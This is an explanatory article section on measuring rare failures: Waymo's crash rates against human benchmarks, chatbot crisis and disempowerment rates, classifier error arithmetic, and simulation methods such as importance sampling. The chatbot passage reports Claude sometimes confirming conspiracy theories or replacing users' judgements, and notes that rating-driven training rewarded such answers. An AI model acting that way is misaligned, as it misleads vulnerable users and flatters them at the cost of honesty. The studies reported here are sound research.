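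It is not clear whether failures on real roads come mostly from a few recurring situations or from a heavy tail of situations that are each very rare. Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Waymo's recalls have repeatedly involved a few situations, such as floods and construction zones, which looks more like the first possibility. But companies seldom issue a recall for something that happened once, so the recalls would probably look like this in either case.

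Even when failures come in many rare kinds, the outlook is better than the arithmetic suggests if one repair can cover many of them. A car can stop for a fallen wardrobe, a loose horse and a collapsed tent without telling them apart. Unusual combinations of familiar objects are harder to handle. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A general rule to stop for unknown obstacles would not help, because each object is familiar.

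Koopman doubts that companies will train their cars to handle enough of these cases without help in the foreseeable future, and points out that they already rely on remote assistants. Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help. Learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations missing from their training, so the car may fail to request help when it most needs it.

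## Failure rates counted in whole fleets and user populations

Once a system is in everyday use, its operator can count failures and exposure directly instead of imagining which situations it will meet. Waymo publishes both figures for its driverless cars. Chatbot companies hold large records of use but release only summaries, and nobody publishes usable figures for service robots.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

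On its Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo compares the number of crashes its driverless cars have had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. From the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, the company counts only those in which nobody was at the wheel, the car was not parked, and it made contact with something. Police records of human crashes also leave out parked vehicles and those that made no contact.

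Waymo then sorts the crashes by severity. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone inside or outside the Waymo car reported an injury. To identify serious-injury crashes, Waymo requests the police report and checks whether the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report does not arrive before publication, Waymo lists the case as unknown, so late reports can temporarily lower the serious-injury count.

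The benchmark rate for human drivers comes from state crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's benchmark includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the lower number would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

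Crash rates also vary within a county. Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each one by the share of its own miles driven there. If its cars drive most of their miles downtown, the downtown crash rate counts most in the benchmark. The company cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so each reported crash represents 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.47, actual crashes. Waymo raises its injury benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries and air bag deployments, so those two are probably slightly too low.

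Waymo leaves freeways out of the benchmark because its driverless cars have driven relatively few miles on them. Including human freeway miles would also make the comparison unfair to cars that mostly drive on city streets. Waymo found that, across 50 regions, the human fatal crash rate is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

A change in federal rules also led Waymo (2025) to stop comparing its cars with human drivers on crashes that caused only property damage. Since June 2025, a company has had to report a crash with no injuries and under $1,000 of damage only if a single vehicle was involved or its own car struck something. No human crash data have a threshold that varies in this way.

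The method used here comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo did the research, but outsiders can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculations. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless total had reached 271.3 million miles.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
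|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

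### What three crashes can prove

The 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three crashes, two in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix. If crashes are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The 95 percent interval for the average number of crashes is then 0.62 to 8.77. At the low end, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the high end, three or fewer would. At the human rate, 58 crashes would be expected, so the interval is 1.1 to 15 percent of that rate, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

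Three crashes are therefore enough to show a large reduction, because the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before chance could plausibly explain the difference. The exact percentage is still uncertain, since three more serious crashes would lower it to 90%.

This calculation covers only chance. It treats the 58 expected crashes as exact, and errors in the benchmark could matter more.

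### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 covering several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car being hit by a parking gate.

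The three researchers read the remaining 736 narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They usually decided against it when someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged 22 percent of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable. Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

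The gap between Waymo and human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that result is based on two crashes.

San Francisco also shows how much the benchmark matters. Waymo's hub gives a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Their rate for Waymo is also lower, 0.31 against 0.67, partly because they left out crashes that few people would report. The reduction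 is 90 percent by Waymo's method and 76 percent by theirs. Both are large, but such percentages are not precise to the second digit when the benchmarks differ by a factor of five.

Waymo claims that its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Waymo's June 2026 data support the claim for serious-injury crashes, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's, but not for injury crashes as a whole, where it is between five and six times Waymo's. For crashes that people would report to police, Teoh and colleagues found a human-to-Waymo ratio of about three.

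### Empty cars and average drivers

In another preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a seat-belt field in the federal reports to identify which cars had passengers. About 52 percent of driverless cars that crashed were empty, so no occupants could be hurt.

Jang then compared the share of crashes that injured anyone, which was 66 percent for human drivers, 28 percent for all driverless cars, and 44 percent for driverless cars with someone on board. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. This adjustment is imperfect because occupied cars may drive different routes, and at different times, than empty ones. It also measures only how severe crashes are, not how often they happen.

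Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that deployments in its own vehicles are 95 percent below the benchmark. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but they could still have a sizeable effect on the injury figures.

There is no sign that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than human drivers' cars, as some people suspect, because they brake abruptly. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, the type with the smallest reduction in the table. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers' cars (the uncertainty interval just includes no difference) and hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often.

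The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo defends comparing its cars with this average because they replace the average driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Newer vehicles explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

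Some critics want to compare Waymo's cars with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC claimed that the cars have a higher rate of crashes causing serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet. The newsletter writer Miller rejects that conclusion. Any such comparison has to account for differences in streets, because Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco.

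Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if the cars do prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. This objection is about how to spend money and political effort, so no crash rate can settle it.

### Deaths are still too few to compare

Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not publish a separate fatality rate, because it has not driven far enough. Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers include 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only one, that would be fairly good evidence of a lower rate, but two would not be, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent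 of the time.

Counts of fatal robotaxi crashes can include crashes that were not the robotaxi's fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that its cars were no worse than an average driver. The fleet then grew much faster than that calculation assumed. Koopman has since said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to know. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, the fleet would reach that distance in about three and a half years.

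### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. In its report on the fourth quarter of that year, Tesla said the service had driven roughly 700,000 miles in total, nearly all with an employee on board as a safety monitor. By Waymo's overall benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.15 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Even a perfect record would therefore have provided almost no evidence about the risk of serious injury.

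By mid-January 2026, federal data listed 14 crashes for Tesla's robotaxi service, or about one per 50,000 miles. Federal reports include collisions that few drivers would report to the police, which may make the rate look worse than it is. Tesla also withheld its crash narratives as confidential, so outsiders could not separate the serious crashes from the trivial ones, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo.

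Tesla has a much larger record, billions of miles, from private cars using its driver assistance. The drivers can correct a mistake before it causes a crash, so the crash rate does not predict how the software would perform alone.

### How a safe average can include a dangerous situation

Waymo's injury record can be accurate even though its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. Most of those incidents injured nobody, so they do not appear in an injury count. The freeway incidents also happened on roads outside the benchmark.

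Even a situation that causes injuries can barely change the average. Austin gave Waymo 25 tickets for passing school buses between August 2025 and early March 2026. If one such pass in 500 injured a child, the expected number of injuries from those 25 passes would be 0.05, compared with a total of about 1,024 for human drivers over all of Waymo's miles. Waymo could handle school buses far worse than people do and still have the same 82 percent reduction.

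If a Waymo car seriously injured a child at a bus stop, the number of serious crashes would rise from three to four, and the reduction in such crashes would fall from 95 percent to 93 percent. Waymo's main safety statistic would hardly change, but the company might have to stop driving near schools across the country.

Waymo could show how well its cars handle stopped school buses by publishing how many they met and how many they passed. It could do the same for construction zones, floods and emergency scenes. None of these figures is on the hub, although the company's logs should contain most of them.

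The average also combines every software release since the service began. Waymo says it does this because smaller groups of miles would contain too few crashes for firm conclusions. This is statistically sensible, but a fault in the newest release would take a long time to affect the average. In the week after an update, an incident report may be better evidence about the cars now on the road than 271 million miles driven mostly on earlier releases.

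The two records are useful for different decisions. The average matters more to someone choosing between riding in a robotaxi and driving across town. Deciding whether the cars should operate near a school at dismissal time requires the rate for that situation, which nobody outside the company has.

### Crisis and disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies can count conversations, but they have no automatic signal, like a car's air bag sensor, to mark the bad ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

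ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent of them was about 1.2 million people. This figure counts users in crisis rather than failures of the model. Many were probably in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice. Readers could calculate a failure rate only if OpenAI also published how often the model answered these people badly.

OpenAI did report that, on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million people would not show how many got a bad answer each week, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty and one person may receive dozens of answers in a week. The definition of a bad answer is also uncertain,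 since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to counting failures of the model. They searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm an elaborate conspiracy theory, declare someone's partner abusive after hearing one side, or write a complete break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

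Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had the potential for severe distortion of beliefs. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and about one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases appeared in about one in 50 to one in 70 conversations, depending on the type.

The researchers counted vulnerable users separately. About one conversation in 300 involved someone whose judgement appeared severely compromised, for instance by a crisis. Such vulnerability made disempowerment more likely but was not itself disempowerment. The main counts are of potential harm, though some people came back and said they regretted acting on what Claude had written.

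User ratings were a poor guide to harm. People rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than others. OpenAI ran into the same problem when it used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were using it and leaving ratings.

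### How classifiers go wrong when cases are rare

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to read 1.5 million private conversations because people could not. After filtering out chats where the issue was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest for severity, and they checked the classifier against human labels. A classifier like this misses some real cases and flags some harmless conversations. When real cases are very rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber them.

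Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations, or 0.1 percent, are harmful. A classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |

The classifier labels more than 99 percent of conversations correctly, but only 15 percent of those it flags are harmful. A company that reported the flagged share as its rate of harmful conversations would publish 0.59 percent, almost six times the true rate. If the company removed every harmful conversation, the classifier would still flag about 0.5 percent of the rest.

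Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005), or 0.1 percent, which is the correct share. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 0.55 percent and the company still used 0.5 percent in the formula, it would estimate a harmful share of about 0.16 percent, which is more than 50 percent too high. To measure the false-alarm rate accurately enough to rule out that error, people would have to check about 80,000 harmless conversations.

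In Anthropic's rarest category, severe distortion of actions, false alarms could account for the entire published rate if the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 6,000. The classifier also misses some real cases, so the rate could be too low or too high. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Comparing two periods is safer, provided the same classifier makes similar errors in both.

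A cheaper way to reduce the problem is to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations and estimate what share were flagged correctly. They also need to check a sample of those the classifier passed to estimate how many it missed. Privacy makes both checks difficult when the conversations are about someone's suicidal thoughts.

A classifier can also repeat the bias of the text it reads. Jang used a language model to extract facts from crash narratives written by the companies that operate the cars. Data on which part of the car was damaged indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. Given only the narratives, the model classified seven of those crashes the same way. Chatbot transcripts have a similar weakness, because the classifier may have only the user's account of a quarrel or an illness.

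Anyone can check Waymo's injury count against the federal reports, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's or Anthropic's estimates this way because the conversations are private and the companies decide what to count. A company could allow a similar check without publishing the conversations by giving an independent auditor access to a random sample.

### Why robots have no comparable rate

Surgical robots are the closest historical example for service robots. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as broken pieces falling into the patient, electrical sparks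 and instruments moving unexpectedly.

The researchers could also estimate a rate, because one company, Intuitive Surgical, made nearly all the robots and published the number of operations performed with them. From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations. This figure differs from the rate at which robots harmed patients, because some people would have died under any surgeon, the reports often do not establish whether the robot was to blame, and other cases never reached the FDA. The FDA warns against using its reports alone to calculate rates. Surgeons also control these robots remotely, so even an accurate rate would be weak evidence about a humanoid that moves on its own.

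Still, surgery has a legal duty to report, a central register and a natural unit of exposure, none of which service robots have in one place. Official American records of robot injuries cover only workers. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a federal census of fatal work injuries, most involving stationary robots. The census does not record how many hours the robots worked.

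Choosing which hours to count would also be a problem. A robot scrubbing an empty supermarket at night adds to its operating time without putting anyone at risk, while an hour in a crowded museum may bring hundreds of people within its reach. The best denominator for injuries would be the time a robot spends moving with someone close enough to be hit. Many robots already have sensors that could measure this, so their makers could start recording it before anyone sets up a register.

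## Simulated driving that makes rare crashes common

Even Waymo's 271 million driverless miles include too few fatal crashes for a comparison with human driving, and fleet data only cover failures that have already happened. In a simulator, engineers can stage any number of dangerous situations without hurting anyone. They can also change the traffic so that a type of crash that would take millions of miles to occur on the road happens every few minutes. It is hard to infer from these artificial crashes what would happen on real roads.

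### Replayed drives and rebuilt crashes

The simplest simulation starts from a recording. When a test driver takes over from the software, engineers replay the log with the software still driving to see whether the car would have hit anything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports these simulated contacts alongside the real ones. In 2019, Waymo recorded 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation.

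A replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs. A recorded cyclist follows the same path whatever the car does, so if the simulated car brakes where the real one did not, the cyclist may ride into it. Engineers then have to replace the recording with a model of how cyclists react, and the result depends partly on that model.

Waymo has also rebuilt fatal crashes in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and the vehicles' data recorders. After Waymo excluded crashes involving vehicles or roads unlike those Waymo uses, 72 remained.

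In 52 simulations, the software replaced the person whose surprising action began the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes without an emergency manoeuvre. In another 39, it replaced the person who had to respond, and it avoided 32 crashes. In three of the remaining seven, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Police had reported many of the drivers in these crashes as impaired, so avoiding the crashes is not a very demanding standard. Waymo therefore built a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). An analyst marks when the surprising event begins and when the danger has become clear. The model uses the time between the two to predict how long the driver takes to respond, based on a line fitted to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. The simulated driver then brakes hard, either in a straight line or while swerving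 left or right, and Waymo counts the best of the three outcomes. No real person always drives like this, since everybody looks away occasionally.

In 16 of the rebuilt crashes, the Waymo car had to brake or swerve urgently. It prevented 12 of them, and the attentive-driver model prevented 10. Waymo estimates that the car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model by 84 percent. The car prevented only two more crashes than the model, and if each of those two could equally well have gone the other way, both would favour Waymo by chance one time in four. The injury result is more consistent, because the car had the lower risk in all six crashes that the model failed to prevent. But all six involved someone turning left across the car's path, so they are closer to variations of one test than to six separate tests.

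The modeled attentive driver takes over from the Waymo car when the danger begins, so both start at the same speed. In one reconstructed crash, the modeled driver had a higher injury risk than the real driver, who had been driving just below the speed limit, while the Waymo car drove at the limit. The test therefore does not compare the speeds that the Waymo car and a human would choose before the danger begins, and neither did Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision.

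Crashes rebuilt from records are also limited to those that human drivers have had. Chandler's records would have given an engineer no reason to test whether a self-driving car might drive around a stopped school bus.

### Thirteen thousand emergencies

Sixteen conflicts are too few to approve a car for a new city. Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the car must respond at once. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made them. Most often, staff act out the scene on a closed track while a car records it with its sensors. Engineers can then move people or vehicles in the recording, or change their speeds, so that a safe pass becomes a near-collision.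 They build scenes entirely in software when staging them would be too dangerous or impractical, such as those with light rail.

Waymo used driving data from each city to choose which scenes to stage. Its cars were 50 times more likely to meet a crowd of over 20 pedestrians in San Francisco than in suburban Chandler, so it staged scenes where people break out of a crowd into the road. In another scene, someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

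Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the attentive-driver model in every group, both in total collisions and in collisions likely to cause serious injury. It passed, but the paper does not report how many collisions either one had, so readers cannot tell by how much.

The result also cannot be converted into crashes per million miles, because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. It concentrated on scenarios in which an attentive driver would crash only some of the time, because one in which every driver avoids a crash cannot distinguish good drivers from poor ones. The tests leave out broken sensors and trouble that the car itself causes, which Waymo covers in other programmes.

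### Searching for a crash

Engineers wrote or recorded those 13,000 scenarios, so the collection mostly reflects what they had seen or imagined. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a learning algorithm that controls the simulated world around the car and searches for events that cause a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars.

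At each moment, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading. It receives a reward for a crash and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. The penalty is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the sequence with the best score is the most probable one that ends in a crash. If a pedestrian's slightly early step has a probability of 0.01 and a small sensor error 0.02, a crash that needs both has a probability of 0.0002. That crash gets a better score than one that needs a pedestrian to sprint backwards into the road.

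The search does not require access to the internals of the car's software, so it works on a system of any complexity. A variant looks for failures that one system has and another does not, which a company could use to check whether an update has made anything worse.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that the algorithm often finds crashes that no driver could have avoided, and keeps finding the same type. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. A search can also exploit an error in the simulator, such as one that lets a pedestrian accelerate faster than a real person can, so engineers should re-create a crash on a track before treating it as a fault in the car.

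A confirmed crash shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. The failure rate is the total probability of every sequence that ends in a crash, and the search finds only a few of them. Suppose the most likely crash sequence has a probability of one in a billion per trip. The total risk is also one in a billion if there are no others, but it rises to about one in a thousand if a million others are about as likely. The share of simulated trips that end in a crash doesn't measure the failure rate either, because the algorithm is designed to raise that share.

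A search that finds nothing is similarly hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, since it requires trials that resemble real use. The algorithm may also have missed the situations that lead to a crash.

### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate randomly chosen traffic situations, each as often as it occurs on real roads, and count the crashes. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation. An estimate with a standard error of 10 percent of the rate needs about 100 crashes. If one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, that takes about ten million simulated trips.

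Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. Let *p* be the share of real trips on which a situation occurs, *q* its share of simulated trips, and *c* the chance that the car crashes in it. The true crash rate is the sum of *p* × *c* over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q* does not change the total:

crash rate = sum of *p* × *c* = sum of *q* × (*p*/*q*) × *c*

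The right-hand side is the average result of trips drawn in the simulated proportions, with each crash counted as *p*/*q* crashes instead of one. This fraction is the crash's weight.

Suppose the driver ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and the car then crashes one time in ten. The true rate is 10 crashes per million trips. An engineer simulates 2,000 trips and has the driver ahead brake violently on half of them. About 100 trips end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or 10 per million. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many trips to produce 100 crashes.

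In this example, the car also faces a danger that the engineer has not thought of. On another 1 in 10,000 trips, a van cuts in sharply, and the car crashes half the time.

| Situation | Share of real trips | Share of simulated trips | Weight of a crash | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent braking ahead | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Van cuts in | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 0.9998 | 0.49995 | 2 | 0 |

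The true rate is now 60 crashes per million trips, most of them involving vans. But 2,000 simulated trips have a 95 percent chance of containing no van crash. Without one, the engineer gets about 100 braking crashes and an estimate of 10 per million, with a narrow 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 12. That estimate is a sixth of the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, a single van crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 1,010 per million, which is about 17 times the true rate. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, even though almost every individual estimate is far off.

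If the engineer had left vans out of the simulation, even the average would be wrong. The sampling distribution must therefore give every possible crash some chance of occurring, and it should make the most likely crashes common. With a perfect distribution, one trip would be enough to estimate the crash rate, but *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models (2017)* notes that choosing that distribution requires already knowing the rate.

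Adaptive methods run a batch of trips, shift the sampling towards the conditions of those that came closest to a crash, and repeat. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive importance sampling to a complete driving system, including the neural networks that process its camera images. On a highway, the method needed 2 to 20 times less simulation than plain sampling. This saving is much smaller than the 5,000-fold saving in the example, where the engineer knew in advance which situation was dangerous.

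### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of commoner ones. To crash, a car must first come within 10 metres of another vehicle, then within 5, then within 2. Because each event includes the next, the probability of the crash is a product:

P(crash) = P(within 10 m) × P(within 5 m, given 10 m) × P(within 2 m, given 5 m) × P(contact, given 2 m)

If each of the four factors is 0.1, their product is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. A probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate, but counting directly would require waiting for a one-in-10,000 event.

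The engineer runs 1,000 random trips and keeps the 100 in which the car came closest to another vehicle. The largest gap among those 100 becomes the first threshold, so the results determine the distances, and each factor before the last is 0.1 by construction. The engineer then uses a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to those trips, such as a slightly later lane change, and keeps only changes that stay within the threshold and are consistent with the real frequencies of traffic. Once this has produced 900 new trips, the engineer again keeps the closest 100. Four stages take about 3,700 trips, whereas counting 100 crashes directly would take a million.

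*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis (2026)* explains how to choose the thresholds. If they are too far apart, each stage becomes a rare-event problem, and if they are too close together, there are too many stages. Errors also multiply, so underestimating each of four factors by 20 percent makes the final figure 59 percent too low. Trips made by altering the same few originals resemble one another, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent trips.

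The method relies on a measure that rises steadily as a crash approaches. A measure based on distance works for a car that follows too closely, but it works badly for a car that waits safely behind a school bus until a remote worker sends the wrong answer. Nothing in the first stage marks that trip as more dangerous than the others, so the engineer would probably discard it.

Companies already use similar techniques, according to practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice (2026)*, a review of how industry tests automated driving. They named the number of variables in a realistic scene as a key limitation. (The same estimators can be applied to language models, with text in place of traffic.)

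### Training the traffic

That limitation also affected importance sampling. It had worked for single manoeuvres, such as a lane change, which a few numbers can describe. A longer drive is much harder because if each of the eight nearest vehicles can choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second, there are about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to solve this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They trained a neural network to decide when a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous, which vehicle, and with what probability. The rest of the time, all vehicles behaved as they do in recordings of ordinary traffic. This also keeps the weights manageable, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at each moment, and a moment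 the network leaves alone has a weight of one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, in which the network only had to cause crashes. Almost every moment of driving is harmless, and the network learned nothing from those moments. The researchers removed the moments that could not soon lead to a crash and joined the rest together. This discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

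To test the full method, they simulated 400-metre trips on a two-lane highway. In normal traffic, the car crashed on 1.58 trips in 10 million. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent took about 190 million trips by plain simulation and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, the reduction ranged from 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

The trained traffic made the car crash on about one trip in 310, roughly 20,000 times the normal rate. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the one from normal traffic. The comparison required 234 million trips in normal traffic, which would contain only about 37 crashes at the normal rate.

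The large plain simulation exposed a serious error that could otherwise have gone unnoticed. In one version of the training, the network collected its own training data. Crashes became much more frequent as it learned, which looked like improvement, but the environment it produced underestimated the true crash rate. The researchers solved the problem by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy. A company testing a much safer car could not practically run a plain simulation large enough to expose such an error.

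The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway track and an urban test track in Michigan, responding to virtual traffic. The virtual vehicles could not hurt anyone, and the car's steering and brakes were real. But its lidar could not detect those vehicles, so such a test is weak evidence about perception, the layer that failed in Tempe. Also, no large robotaxi fleet uses Autoware.

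Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because, on average, it matches the result from their simulated normal traffic. They built that traffic from driving data and argue that it can represent the real world, but agreement between two simulations cannot test that claim.

### Generated crashes and generated worlds

Newer work tries to make the simulated events more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors (2026)* describes CrashSim, a system that generates crashes in four stages: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, reacts, and collides. Earlier generators could produce a collision without the human behaviour that normally leads up to it. In the paper's tests, CrashSim matched real records of reaction times, braking and 16 types of crash more closely than competing methods did.

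One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If 40 percent of real crashes are rear-end collisions and 60 percent are other types, while a simulator produces 30 and 70 percent, the distance is 0.1. A distance of zero means the shares match exactly, but it doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so a simulator could score zero and still produce crashes ten times too often.

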